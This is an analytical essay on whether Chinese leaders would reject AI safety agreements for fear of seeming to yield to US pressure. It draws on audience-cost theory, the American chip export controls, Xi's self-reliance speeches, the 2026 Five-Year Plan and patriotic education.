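# Beijing's Aversion to Appearing to Yield to American Pressure on Technology

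## What yielding to American pressure means and why it could be costly

The United States and China develop most of the world's strongest AI systems, and many proposals for limiting the dangers of those systems need both governments to take part. Domestic politics may lead China's leaders to refuse a safety measure they would otherwise accept, because accepting it would look like submission to Washington.

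The worry is partly historical. Chinese schooling and Party speeches give a central place to what China calls the century of humiliation, from 1839 to 1949, when foreign powers defeated and partly occupied the country. Since 2018 the US government has tightened its export controls, which require a licence, often refused, to sell listed technology to China. China's leaders present the controls as a repeat of the old foreign domination, and they have responded with self-reliance, the policy that China must master key technologies itself. A leader who has made that comparison for years may find it awkward to sign a limit on AI that an American president asked for.

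Whether Beijing appears to yield depends on what people believe about its decision. Suppose Washington proposes that both countries test their strongest models before release to see whether they can help someone build a biological weapon. Chinese officials might want such tests for their own reasons. Few people in China would call the tests a surrender if Beijing introduced them as a Chinese regulation, but many might if it introduced them a week after an American threat of new chip restrictions.

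### Who could punish a Chinese leader

Political scientists use the term audience cost for the domestic political penalty a leader suffers for being seen to back down. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a war of attrition in which two leaders choose at each moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. The penalty for backing down grows as the public confrontation goes on. This discourages bluffing, so each side learns something about how much the other cares.

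In Fearon's theory, a leader suffers politically for retreating from a public stand. The claim about AI is broader, because it holds that a leader suffers for giving a foreign rival what it asked for, even if he never vowed to refuse. Evidence about broken vows, which make a leader look unreliable, does not necessarily apply to concessions to Washington, which make him look weak. The survey experiments in China by Li and Chen (2018) and in Weiss and Dafoe's *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019) mostly concern broken vows.

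Chinese voters cannot remove Xi Jinping, so any penalty for yielding would have to come from others, most obviously senior Party figures. Elites in a one-party state can depose a leader if he cannot stop them from coordinating, and they have reason to try if their own careers will survive his fall. Both conditions held in Moscow in 1964, when Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him. He did not control the security police, and nearly all the top officials kept their posts. The conditions are weaker where the leader controls appointments and the security services. Xi has led the Party since 2012, and China's legislature abolished the presidential term limit in 2018, so an open revolt over an AI agreement looks unlikely. A rival could still use a humiliating deal against him in less open disputes over posts or the succession.

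The military is harder to classify. Officers could delay carrying out a restraint they disliked, but those who object to a limit on military AI probably object to losing a weapon. They would object just as much if China had proposed the limit itself, so their objection belongs with the material costs of the agreement.

The public can punish a government for yielding by protesting in the streets. Weiss (2013) argued in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* that nationalist protests visibly expose an authoritarian government's vulnerability at home. Because repressing them is risky and damaging, a government that allows them gives foreign negotiators some reason to believe that it cannot easily concede. Her argument also implies that the government partly controls this penalty, since officials decide whether to allow or stifle protests.

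### When Beijing would accept

One inequality keeps the parts of the claim separate. Beijing accepts an agreement if

B − K − pA > 0

where B is the benefit of the agreement to China's leaders, K is its material cost (lost military or commercial capability, for instance), A is the domestic penalty for yielding, and p is the chance that the audience sees the agreement as yielding. The units are arbitrary and the numbers below are only illustrations.

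If B = 10, K = 6 and A = 10, the agreement is worth 10 − 6 = 4 on its merits and the expected penalty is 10p. Beijing therefore accepts only if p is below 0.4. With the same terms, the deal goes through at p = 0.3, where its net value is +1, but fails at p = 0.5, where its net value is −1.

Beijing accepts an agreement when p < (B − K)/A. If K exceeds B, it refuses, however tactfully the agreement is presented. If A is smaller than B − K, it accepts even when everyone in China sees a surrender. The fear of looking weak can therefore decide the outcome only when an agreement is worth having but its net benefit, B − K, is smaller than the penalty, A. If China's leaders put B at 20 because they thought a measure essential to prevent a catastrophe, they would accept it even at p = 1, because 20 − 6 − 10 = 4.

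Both governments can change p. Washington can change it through how publicly it makes demands and what it threatens, and Beijing through what it lets the press print. A week before Donald Trump's first inauguration in 2017, a leaked order reportedly told Chinese outlets to use only copy from Xinhua, the state news agency, on relations with the United States, and forbade unauthorised criticism of Trump. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017), which describes the order, warns that such leaks are hard to authenticate. The penalty A can change too, since by Fearon's logic it rises once Beijing has publicly vowed not to give way.

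From a refusal alone, researchers can infer only that K + pA was at least as large as B. If K = 6 and p = 0.5, B − K − pA is −1, and Beijing refuses because it fears looking weak. The result is also −1 if K = 11 and p = 0, but then Beijing refuses because the deal is bad. Chinese officials could give the same speech about sovereignty in both situations. To tell them apart, researchers need cases in which p changes but the terms stay the same, such as when a UN body proposes a limit that Washington had proposed before. With p at 0.1, the government with K = 6 accepts (10 − 6 − 1 = 3), while the government with K = 11 still refuses.

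### Other reasons to refuse

The simplest alternative explanation is material interest, meaning a high K. If the two sides agreed to cap the computing power used to train AI while the United States was ahead, the cap would hold China in second place. China's plans also predate the pressure. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) dates China's national chip policy, which aims for a world-leading industry by 2030, to 2014, four years before Washington started to tighten its chip controls. A government with such a plan would dislike limits on computing even if its pride were not at stake.

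Mistrust of Washington reduces B, the expected benefit of an agreement. Suppose Chinese leaders see even odds that the United States will keep its side, and the agreement is worthless to them if it does not. The expected benefit falls from 10 to 5, and 5 − 6 gives −1 even before counting any domestic reaction. Triolo, in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, argued that the breadth of the American controls makes them look like a means of slowing China's economy, which strengthens Chinese hardliners and complicates negotiation. He expects Beijing to be more willing to talk about AI governance if Washington narrows the controls. Triolo is a partner in a consultancy and a firm critic of the controls, and his essay is more an informed reading of Beijing's motives than direct evidence of them.

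Beijing may also be refusing as a bargaining tactic, ready to accept but holding out for better terms. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) reports that in disputes between states, high audience costs make it harder for a government to back down and so push its opponent to do so. If so, Beijing gains whenever Washington believes that A is large, whether or not it is. In 2025, after Washington approved sales of the H20, a chip that the American firm Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market, Chinese officials raised security concerns about it. The Congressional Research Service thought Beijing might be using those "purported" concerns to press for technical disclosures and better chips. Weiss's work on protests is a reason not to separate tactics from audience costs too sharply, since a government can also use a real danger at home to bargain abroad.

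The explanations differ in what should change Beijing's mind:

| Explanation | What should turn refusal into acceptance | What should matter little |
|---|---|---|
| Audience cost (pA is high) | A different sponsor, quieter talks or joint authorship, on the same terms | Better inspection of American laboratories |
| Material interest (K is high) | Looser limits, or exemptions for Chinese industry and the military | Who proposed the agreement |
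| Mistrust (B is low) | Verification, or American steps taken first and hard to reverse | Whether the Chinese public notices |
| Bargaining (refusal is a pose) | A sufficient payment, possibly unrelated to AI | Face-saving language with nothing attached |

A demand that Washington first lift its chip controls is consistent with every explanation in the table. Beijing could be naming what it wants in return for an agreement, testing Washington's good faith, seeking compensation for a material loss, or trying to make the agreement look like an exchange between equals.

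### American chip controls since 2022

The export controls are the main pressure Beijing might seem to yield to. Washington's earlier measures had mostly targeted single companies, such as the telecommunications firms ZTE and Huawei. From 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, restricted a whole class of technology. The list's entries up to August 2025 come from the Congressional Research Service, except where another source is given.

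- October 2022: BIS required licences for certain advanced chips and for equipment to make them. China accused Washington of trying to "maliciously block and suppress Chinese businesses", according to Free Malaysia Today's *The US-China chip war in dates* (2025). Nvidia then slowed the links between its chips to get under the threshold and sold the modified versions in China.
- October 2023: BIS extended the licence requirement to those modified chips. Nvidia responded with the H20.
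- December 2024: BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, along with more chipmaking equipment. It added 140 organisations to the Entity List, the list of foreign organisations to which American firms may sell controlled goods only under licence.
- January to May 2025: The outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with China in the most restricted tier. The Trump administration abandoned it in May.
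- April to August 2025: Washington required a licence for the H20, then approved sales in return for 15% of the proceeds. In July it also dropped a new licence requirement for chip-design software, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets.
- September to November 2025: BIS extended the Entity List to affiliates of listed firms, then suspended the change for a year. The suspension now runs to 10 January 2027, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).
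- December 2025 to January 2026: Trump announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's stronger H200 for a 25% fee, as the law firm Pillsbury reports. BIS then moved such chips to case-by-case review, with conditions that it set out in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).
- 31 May 2026: In guidance to exporters, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that advanced chips for companies headquartered in China still need a licence when those companies operate abroad.
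- 19 November 2026: A rule on remote access took effect. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in foreign data centres without importing them. Sellers now need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides such companies with computing power above a set threshold, which works out at roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

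American controls are tightening over the long run, but erratically enough to feed mistrust. Within two years, sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China went from legal to blocked to legal for a fee. The fees and the exchange of Chinese magnets for American software also taught Beijing that Washington will trade its controls, which gives Beijing a reason to hold out. Timing matters too. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Washington issued the remote-access rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi for the third time that year. If Xi had accepted an AI limit during that trip, he would have done so within days of a new American restriction.

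### Which Chinese statements carry authority

Beijing answered the rule the next day. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that a Foreign Ministry spokesperson called it economic coercion. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and complained that the rule departed from the consensus between the two heads of state, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Eight days earlier, in the same newspaper, Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026) reported that Chinese experts had urged Washington to stop using new restrictions as bargaining leverage. Unlike the experts' advice, which binds nobody, the ministry's threat is a public statement of the government's position.

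Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of Chinese politics, put the principle this way: the authority of a comment depends on the issuer's place in the institutional hierarchy. The China Project built a guide on her scheme, which Michael Swaine of the Carnegie Endowment had published. With one addition for social media, the order runs roughly as follows:

1. Speeches by Xi and other top leaders.
2. Statements by ministries and their spokespeople.
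3. Editorials in the People's Daily, which represent the paper and through it the Party's Central Committee.
4. People's Daily commentaries under the pen name Zhong Sheng, which sounds like "voice of China" or "voice of the centre". Swaine first treated these as quasi-authoritative and later demoted them to the upper end of the non-authoritative sources.
5. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Officials often use it to signal their thinking, but they can disown what appears there.
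6. Individual scholars, and commentary in the Global Times, a commercial paper subordinate to the People's Daily.

Foreign reporters often misjudge which Chinese statements are authoritative, because the Global Times is quick and quotable while ministries can take a day or two to respond. RAND's *The Signal and the Noise* (2021) judged threats against Australia by Hu Xijin, then the editor of the Global Times, extremely unlikely to be an authoritative signal, partly because no other government or media outlet had amplified them.

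The least authoritative sources on the list are still useful for studying audience costs. Weiss told The China Project that the first, non-authoritative pieces hint at domestic pressure on the government, though she added that officials could shut that pressure down and have chosen not to. An angry column is therefore some evidence that A is high, but weaker evidence if censors let it through to impress Washington. Statements from the top establish Beijing's position, but a bluffing government would also want its most senior people to make them.

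## Party texts on self-reliance in science and technology

Xi Jinping has told officials for more than a decade that China must not depend on foreigners for its most important technologies. His speeches carry more authority than any other Chinese text, so a deal that contradicted them would be hard to hide from the Party. The doctrine of self-reliance is much older than the American chip controls, so it cannot simply be a reaction to American pressure.

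Mao Zedong's slogan was *zili gengsheng*, roughly "regeneration through one's own efforts". Its best success story came after 1960, when the Soviet Union withdrew the experts who had been helping China with industry and nuclear technology. Without them, China tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and launched a satellite in 1970. Xi invoked this history in April 2018, during a trade dispute with the first Trump administration. He called for self-reliance and praised China's Cold War achievements on a visit to high-tech facilities, according to New America's *Xi Jinping Puts 'Indigenous Innovation' and 'Core Technologies' at the Center* (2018). The bomb is a poor precedent for anyone who wants limits on AI, because both superpowers would have preferred China to go without it and the Party still counts it among its proudest achievements.

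### Core technology and the Opium War

Xi was arguing for technological self-reliance before Washington had given him much reason to. *Lost in Translation*, a blog post by the American intelligence company Strider, quotes him telling members of China's political advisory body in March 2013 that everyone wanted to sell China technology when it was weak, but now nobody would, for fear that it would grow stronger. He added that money could not buy core technologies, especially military ones.

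Three years later Xi (2016), in *Speech at the Work Conference for Cybersecurity and Informatization*, called foreign control of core technology China's "greatest hidden danger". He compared an internet company that relies on foreign components to a house built on another person's foundation. He said China had been an economic power until it missed the industrial revolution and fell behind, and that after the Opium War it "let itself be trampled on". The information revolution was a new opportunity, he said, and China must never lose such an opportunity again.

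In that story, China suffered both from foreign aggression and because it missed a technological revolution. A Chinese leader who believes the second part has a reason to oppose a cap on AI whoever proposes it. The missed revolution therefore adds to K, the material cost of an agreement, and the memory of being trampled on adds to A, the penalty for yielding. Xi combines the two, which is one reason we cannot tell from his speeches which would cause a refusal.

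Xi Jinping's diagnosis of China's technological dependence hardly changed when American pressure began. In May 2016 he complained that the country's dependence on others for core technologies "has not changed fundamentally", as Xinhua's *President Xi says China faces major science, technology 'bottleneck'* (2016) reported. He used nearly the same sentence before China's scientific academies in May 2018, weeks after Washington began tightening its controls. In 2018 he added that China cannot get key technologies by asking for them, buying them or begging for them. Asking and buying are ordinary diplomacy and commerce, but begging is shameful, so the phrase turns a supply problem into a question of national dignity. This is about as close as the technology speeches come to expressing a fear of looking weak.

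Xi's 2018 speech reached a wider audience when the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* printed a long extract, *Strive to Become the World's Primary Center for Science* (Xi, 2021), alongside the release of a new five-year plan. In October 2020 a plenum of the Party's Central Committee had already made self-reliance in science and technology the "strategic support" for national development. Xinhua (2021) reported that Xi repeated the phrase to scientists the following May. The newer slogan, *zili ziqiang*, adds self-strengthening to self-reliance. The Party Congress of October 2022 set 2035 as the date for achieving both at a high level. The Congress opened nine days after Washington announced its first sweeping chip controls, too soon for them to have shaped its main report much. In March 2023 the leadership created a Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party body above the science ministry.

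That month Xi also told business representatives that Western countries, led by the United States, were pursuing all-round containment, encirclement and suppression of China. He had usually been vaguer. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that a 2018 Chinese newspaper series on chokepoint technologies was unusually detailed. Policy documents often complain that "others" control key technologies but rarely specify who they are. A leader who has blamed only "others" can sign an agreement with Washington without visibly contradicting himself. Xi made that somewhat harder by naming the United States. He probably also made people in China more likely to see any later American proposal as a demand from the country that is holding them back.

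### "Development is the greatest security"

The sentence most often relevant to a capability freeze comes from a speech that was not about AI. In *New Asian Security Concept For New Progress in Security Cooperation*, delivered at a regional security forum in Shanghai on 21 May 2014, Xi (2014) proposed that Asian security should be common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable. He explained sustainable security by saying that "development means the greatest security and the master key to regional security issues" for most Asian countries. He also recommended better living standards, a narrower wealth gap and regional economic integration. Jamestown Foundation's *Development is the Key to Peace* interpreted this as a new definition of security, in which trade and integration come first and territorial conflicts are secondary.

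A month earlier Xi had introduced his "holistic" concept of national security at home. It extends security from armies and borders to the economy, technology, culture and the environment, and puts political security first, meaning above all the Party's hold on power. On this view economic growth is a security matter because it pays for the military and keeps the public content. A government that thinks this way will count a freeze on AI as a loss of security as well as income. But if officials came to believe that a more capable model might escape their control, or help people organise against the Party, the same concept would give them a reason to stop that model.

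Just before the famous sentence in the Shanghai speech, Xi qualified it by calling development the foundation of security and security the precondition for development. In 2016 he told the cybersecurity conference that the two must "progress in step". Officials can therefore quote him on either side of an argument about AI safety.

A related formula is that failure to develop is the greatest insecurity. Xi did not say this in Shanghai, and it does not follow from what he did say. Exercise may be the best medicine without a day of rest being the worst disease. Under Xi's statement, Beijing could weigh the harm of an AI freeze against the chance of a catastrophe. Under the related formula, a freeze is itself the worst danger, and no ordinary risk from AI could justify it. Even then, a freeze that stopped both countries at the same level would worry Beijing less than one that kept the United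 States ahead.

Chinese diplomats have carried the 2014 vocabulary into AI. In the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative (*全球人工智能治理倡议*), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asks countries to apply the same four-part concept of security and to give development and security equal weight. Liu and Xu (2025) go further in *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践*, an article on China's approach to global AI safety, by listing the faster development of China's own AI among the ways China puts that concept into practice. On their account, it would be strange to slow AI down for the sake of safety. But they are academics at a university's school of Marxism, so their article shows how scholars can extend the doctrine but doesn't establish what Xi has decided.

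### What the 2026 plan requires of officials

China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan on 12 March 2026. The plan guides more detailed policies on industry, technology, trade and investment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). It runs to 2030, so any AI agreement in the next few years would have to coexist with it.

The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, in EUCLERA's English translation, promises "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits, basic software and several other fields. It calls for high-performance AI chips, larger national computing hubs, research on "pathways towards general AI", and growth of more than 7% a year in research and development spending. That spending reached about 3.9 trillion yuan, or 2.8% of a GDP of just over 140 trillion yuan. Growth of 7% a year for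 five years would raise it by about 40%, to roughly 5.5 trillion yuan at constant prices. The figure includes spending by companies as well as the state, so it is only partly a budget commitment.

Research spending grew by 9.1% in 2025, so China could slow that growth and still meet the plan's research target. The plan divides its 20 main indicators into binding ones, for which the government assigns responsibility to particular regions and departments, and "anticipatory" ones, which it promotes by creating favourable conditions. The research target is anticipatory. The eight binding indicators concern schooling, the environment, grain and energy, and none of the 20 measures AI capability or computing power. A provincial governor whose data centres stood idle under an AI agreement would therefore not miss a binding national target because of it.

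He might still worry about his career. The plan makes political commitment the first criterion for choosing officials. Regions and departments must report to the Central Committee on how they carry it out, and auditors and discipline inspectors check on them. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* describes how provincial leaders across China quickly declared their agreement in public after Xi called for self-reliance in AI at a Politburo study session in April 2025. Officials who did so and then spent money on chips and computing centres have something to lose from a freeze. That loss belongs mostly with K, like an officer's loss of a weapon, although an official who wanted to protect his investment would be wise to complain about national humiliation instead.

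How far an AI agreement would conflict with the plan depends on what it restricted:

| Possible agreement | Passages in the plan that favour it | Passages that count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of models before release | A system for evaluating model capabilities; security assessments | Protection of state secrets, if foreigners took part |
| Warnings about dangerous AI incidents | Risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Protection of state secrets, if the warnings revealed sensitive systems |
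| A cap on computing power for training | "Orderly development" of computing infrastructure | Expansion of computing hubs; feasibility studies for ultra-large clusters |
| A halt to more capable models | Management of AI risks over the whole life cycle | Research towards general AI; leading positions in more fields of technology |

Beijing could present tests or incident warnings as the execution of its own plan, which would keep p low, but it could not easily present a halt that way. If an evaluation shows that the plan needs adjusting, the State Council, China's cabinet, can propose changes, which need the approval of the Central Committee and then of the legislature's standing committee. A leader who wanted a halt could use that procedure, but he would have to tell a large part of the political elite what he was giving up.

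### Openness and controllable AI

Xi has never presented self-reliance as isolation. In the 2016 speech he described two camps, one that wanted to shake off foreign technology altogether and one that wanted to build on it, and said that both were too absolute. He said China should decide which technologies it could import safely, import and improve, or develop with foreigners, and which it must create alone. In the 2018 speech that included the line about begging, he said that independent innovation takes place in an open environment and that China could not go forward "with closed doors". In *Speech at the Nationwide S&T Conference*, Xi (2024) again told scientists to persist in open cooperation.

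These passages are weaker evidence of flexibility than they first appear. Scientific openness brings foreign knowledge into China, so Xi can want it for the same reason he wants self-reliance, whereas a limit on AI would require him to give something up. His remarks on risk are more useful, and the best source for them is the Politburo session of April 2025, the second that the Party's top leadership had devoted to AI. According to Xinhua's official summary, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi told his colleagues to master high-end chips and foundational software and to build an "autonomously controllable" system of AI hardware and software. He then said that AI brings unprecedented risks, and asked for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep it safe, reliable and controllable. He also wanted countries to form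 global governance frameworks and standards "at an early date".

In that summary Xi applied self-reliance to the supply of technology and cooperation to the rules for using it. On a strict reading, an agreement on AI safety need not violate the doctrine. If China and the United States both promised to test whether their models could help with biological weapons, China would not depend on an American supplier for anything. An agreement would conflict with the doctrine if verification required American chips or software inside Chinese data centres, or if a cap on computing power fixed China's position while its chip industry was still behind. A hostile critic in Beijing could also accuse Xi of betraying self-reliance over the testing promise, but would have to stretch Xi's words to do it.

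Xi uses "controllable" in two senses. When he talks about chips and software, "autonomously controllable" means that foreigners cannot cut off or interfere with the supply. When he talks about AI risk, "controllability" means that the technology does what people intend. Only the second sense has much in common with what AI safety researchers in other countries mean by control.

Fearon's theory predicts a penalty for leaders who retreat from a public stand, and Xi has repeatedly taken such a stand on core technology. If he accepted an arrangement that left China permanently dependent on American chips, any official could quote Xi's speeches against him. But in the speeches and plans discussed here, he has not vowed to refuse limits on AI. The penalty should therefore be strongest for concessions on chips and computing, and weaker for concessions on testing or emergency contacts.

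Even an emphatic commitment may not last. Xi praised the zero-Covid policy in his report to the Party Congress in October 2022, and the government abandoned it less than two months later, after protests and heavy economic damage. The reversal shows that the Party can drop a policy closely tied to its leader when the policy does enough material harm. But foreign governments had not forced the reversal, so it is weak evidence of how damaging it would be to yield to Washington. The speeches also don't show what Xi would accept in private, since he would give the same speeches if he were bluffing.

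State media have also given some space to the case for slowing down. In February 2026, a month before the legislature approved the plan, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an interview headed "Better slow than sorry". A People's Daily commentator interviewed Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who discussed an open letter calling for a temporary prohibition on superintelligence and explained why safety should be the top priority. China Daily added that the views were not necessarily its own, and a single scholar carries little authority. But censors would probably not have let an English-language state newspaper print the interview if they regarded every call for restraint as a surrender to foreign pressure.

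## School teaching and press writing on humiliation and foreign chokepoints

Few Chinese people read Xi's speeches on technology closely, but nearly everyone who has gone through school since the early 1990s has studied the century of humiliation. Those lessons about past surrenders should affect whether they would see an AI agreement as another surrender.

The story begins with the Opium War of 1839 to 1842, when Britain defeated China, took Hong Kong and forced open Chinese ports. It continues through defeat by Japan in 1895 and the Japanese invasion of the 1930s, and ends with the Communist victory in 1949. It centres on the "unequal treaties", in which foreign powers took territory, payments and legal privileges and gave China almost nothing in return.

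### Patriotic education since 1991

The humiliation story has not always been this prominent in Chinese schools. Wang (2008) writes in *National Humiliation, History Education, and the Politics of Historical Memory* that historians under Mao wrote about class struggle and Communist victories, and blamed China's weakness mainly on its own corrupt rulers. The political scientist William Callahan, whom Wang cites, found no new book on national humiliation in the National Library's records between 1947 and 1990.

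The Party changed how it taught history after it crushed the Tiananmen protests of 1989. Days after the crackdown, Deng Xiaoping told military commanders that the Party's biggest mistake of the past decade had been in education, because it had not told people enough about "what China was like in the old days". In March 1991 Jiang Zemin, the new Party leader, asked the education minister for modern history lessons starting as early as kindergarten. An official outline that August gave schools three years to comply. It described history teaching as a defence against hostile foreign powers that hoped to end Communist rule by "peaceful evolution".

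New textbooks followed in 1992, and they gradually shifted from portraying China as a victor to portraying it as a victim. Zuo Zongtang, known to Americans as General Tso, had been a villain for suppressing a peasant rebellion, but the new books made him a hero, crediting him with defeating Russian incursions. Modern Chinese history became a required 99-hour high school course. Applicants for science and engineering degrees did not take the history exam, but they had to answer questions on the subject in their politics exam. In 1995 the government also named 100 model sites for patriotic visits, 40 of which commemorate wars or conflicts with foreigners.

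Xi has taken the campaign further. In *The Past's Transformative Power* (Wilson Quarterly, 2020), Wang describes how the whole country moved to a single set of history textbooks by 2017. The new books cut coverage of the Cultural Revolution from four pages to one and dropped the statement that it was Mao's mistake. Xi has also tied the humiliation to the national goal of "rejuvenation", so pupils now learn about past defeats as the start of a recovery the Party is leading.

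The Party has made this history part of its claim to rule. In 2001 Jiang listed among its achievements that it had "thoroughly ended the history of humiliating diplomacy". A leader who signed what looked like a humiliating agreement would therefore damage the Party's own account of why it governs. He could also be called a traitor, since the textbooks blame China's troubles on "corrupt traitors" as well as foreign aggression, as Callahan (2008) points out in *China: The Pessoptimist Nation*. Callahan gives the example of Jin Jing, a woman in a wheelchair who became a national hero in 2008 for resisting protesters during the Olympic torch relay in Paris. A few weeks later, Chinese internet users denounced her as a traitor because she would not support a boycott of the French supermarket chain Carrefour. Her case shows how quickly people can make the accusation, although Xi, unlike Jin, controls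 the censors.

The unequal treaties imposed obligations on China that the foreign powers did not accept themselves. A promise by both countries to test their models would not resemble those treaties, but inspections would if American inspectors could enter Chinese data centres and Chinese inspectors could not enter American ones.

### Learning the story and believing it

Wang's documents show what officials wanted pupils to learn, and comparing textbooks from different years shows how the emphasis changed. Neither shows whether pupils believed what they were taught, because a pupil who thinks the story is propaganda still has to write it down in the exam. One critic of Wang's work compared patriotic education to a radio programme that young people can switch off. Wang answered that they cannot, because it now fills television, museums and public holidays. But he also reports that many viewers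 mock the patriotic war dramas, including one in which a Communist soldier tears a Japanese soldier in half with his bare hands.

Callahan thinks much of the feeling is real. He believes ordinary people help produce this nationalism as well as consume it, and that it is "out of anyone's control". But he was writing during the Beijing Olympics and drew on the angriest incidents of that year, which are a poor guide to what most people thought. Researchers can get a better idea of what people believe by comparing similar students who used different textbooks, as one study of a later curriculum reform did.

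Some of the people who could punish a Chinese leader may hardly need to believe the textbook. A rival in the Party can accuse the leader of humiliating the country as long as the rival expects that other officials will not dare to dispute the accusation in public.

### "The backward get beaten"

The slogan *luohou jiuyao aida*, roughly "the backward get beaten", connects technology to the story of national humiliation. Stalin made a similar argument in a 1931 speech, *Tasks of Business Executives*, when he told Soviet managers that the law of the exploiters was "to beat the backward and the weak" and that their country must therefore stop lagging behind. The artist Cai Guo-Qiang, in an Asia Society interview, remembered the Chinese slogan as an acknowledgement that China was behind, meant to wake people up. Wang notes that the Party has used the slogan to justify new weapons, the nuclear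 programme and crewed spaceflight.

The slogan puts much of the blame for the humiliation on China's own weakness, since its premise is that strong countries will always beat weak ones. On this view, no foreign promise can make China safe while it is behind. Like Xi's story of the missed industrial revolution, that is a reason to oppose an AI cap, whoever proposes it.

Chinese accounts of technology usually add three later episodes in which foreigners withheld what China needed:

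- **The Western embargo.** The United States and its allies set up CoCom, a committee that agreed on which technologies to keep from the Soviet bloc, in 1949. A related body called ChinCom applied controls to China. *Hard Then, Harder Now* lists computers, telecommunications systems, metalworking machinery and power-generating equipment among the controlled goods. CoCom disbanded in 1994.
- **The Soviet withdrawal of 1960.** Moscow recalled its technical experts.
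- **The sanctions after Tiananmen.** In 1989 the United States and the European Community stopped selling arms to China. Washington also restricted exports of satellites and police equipment.

Whoever recites this list can add the chip controls as one more case of the same treatment, though the governments involved had little in common. Western governments acted in two of the episodes, once in response to the killing of protesters, while in 1960 it was the Soviet Union, then a communist ally. The list also leaves out the 1980s, when the Reagan administration loosened technology controls on China because it wanted help against the Soviet Union. The 1960 episode is the most useful of the three to the Party, because China built its bomb anyway.

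### Thirty-five chokepoints

*Qia bozi*, to grip someone by the neck, became a standard term for technological dependence after a newspaper series in 2018. Science and Technology Daily, which belongs to China's science ministry, published 35 articles between April and July, each on a technology that China had to import. The series began a few days after Washington cut the telecommunications company ZTE off from American parts. The Register's *Revealed* reports that CSET called the series a rare admission of economic and technological vulnerability.

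The reporters described dependence in physical terms. One wrote that Canon Tokki, a Japanese company that makes a machine for producing screens, was "holding the industry by the throat", in the translation CSET published as *35 Key "Stranglehold" Technologies* (2021). Another compared foreign aircraft-design software to the magic headband in the novel *Journey to the West*, which tightens around the Monkey King's head when his master recites a spell.

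Ben Murphy analysed the series for CSET, recording the foreign suppliers and Chinese competitors for each technology, along with the causes of each chokepoint and the proposed solutions. The *Appendix* to his study complicates the idea that China saw these chokepoints as American. For at least ten of the 35 technologies, including the machines that print chips, it lists only Japanese, European or Taiwanese companies as leading suppliers. A Chinese firm already owned Germany's KUKA, one of the four foreign companies that dominated robot software.

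The causes were largely domestic too:

| Technology | Leading foreign suppliers | Reasons for China's weakness | Proposed cures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photolithography machines, which print chips | ASML, Nikon, Canon | Skills that take decades to build and that blueprints do not convey | Long-term training of specialists |
| Chip-design software | Cadence, Synopsys, Mentor | Few users, so little feedback | The same priority as aviation and military technology |
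| Indium tin oxide targets, used to make screens | Mitsui, Tosoh, Samsung and others | Uneven quality, buyers' preference for imports, price cuts by foreign rivals | A state project for better furnaces and support for five or six companies |
| Heavy-duty gas turbines | GE, Mitsubishi, Siemens, Ansaldo | Suppliers' refusal to transfer designs, too little basic research | Long-term testing and research |
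| Aircraft-design software | Dassault, Ansys, Siemens and others | Developers' neglect of upgrades and ease of use | Policies to encourage domestic software, more patience in judging researchers |

Murphy found that Chinese companies, including state-owned ones, often chose foreign components because they doubted the quality of Chinese ones. An engineer at a maker of underwater connectors told the newspaper that an oil company had refused to use domestic models because a failure would cost it too much. Universities made discoveries that no company turned into products. The reporters put some of the blame on foreign suppliers of screen materials, writing that they had cut prices so far that more than 20 Chinese producers suffered huge losses. That complaint is about competitors and has little to do with Washington.

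Murphy could not always tell why the reporters wrote what they did. For example, only the article on steel for rocket engines names no foreign company or country as the leader. He suggests the newspaper may not have wanted to reveal whom China was copying, which is a reasonable guess, but nothing in the article confirms it.

### Critics who blamed China

On 21 June 2018, while the series was still running, the newspaper's editor-in-chief, Liu Yadong, spoke at a meeting called "Where Are Our Bottlenecks?". China Media Project's *This Week in China's Media* reports that he attacked the popular boast that China had produced "four new great inventions": high-speed rail, mobile payment, shared bicycles and online shopping. He said China still lagged far behind the United States and that those who claimed otherwise had "fooled the leadership, the public and even themselves", as quoted in Leng's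 *China must stop fooling itself it is a world leader in science*.

Liu found the causes within China, listing weak scientific theory, missing skills and a lack of patience, according to Chemistry World's *Policy change looks to move away from scientific hype*. In a later speech he called a "lack of scientific spirit" the deepest cause and complained of corruption and fraud among academics, South China Morning Post's *A century on, China still lacks the drive for scientific truth* reports. Cold War research gives some support to this kind of explanation. *Hard Then, Harder Now* concludes that the Soviet Union obtained many forbidden technologies but fell behind because its economy could not absorb and spread them.

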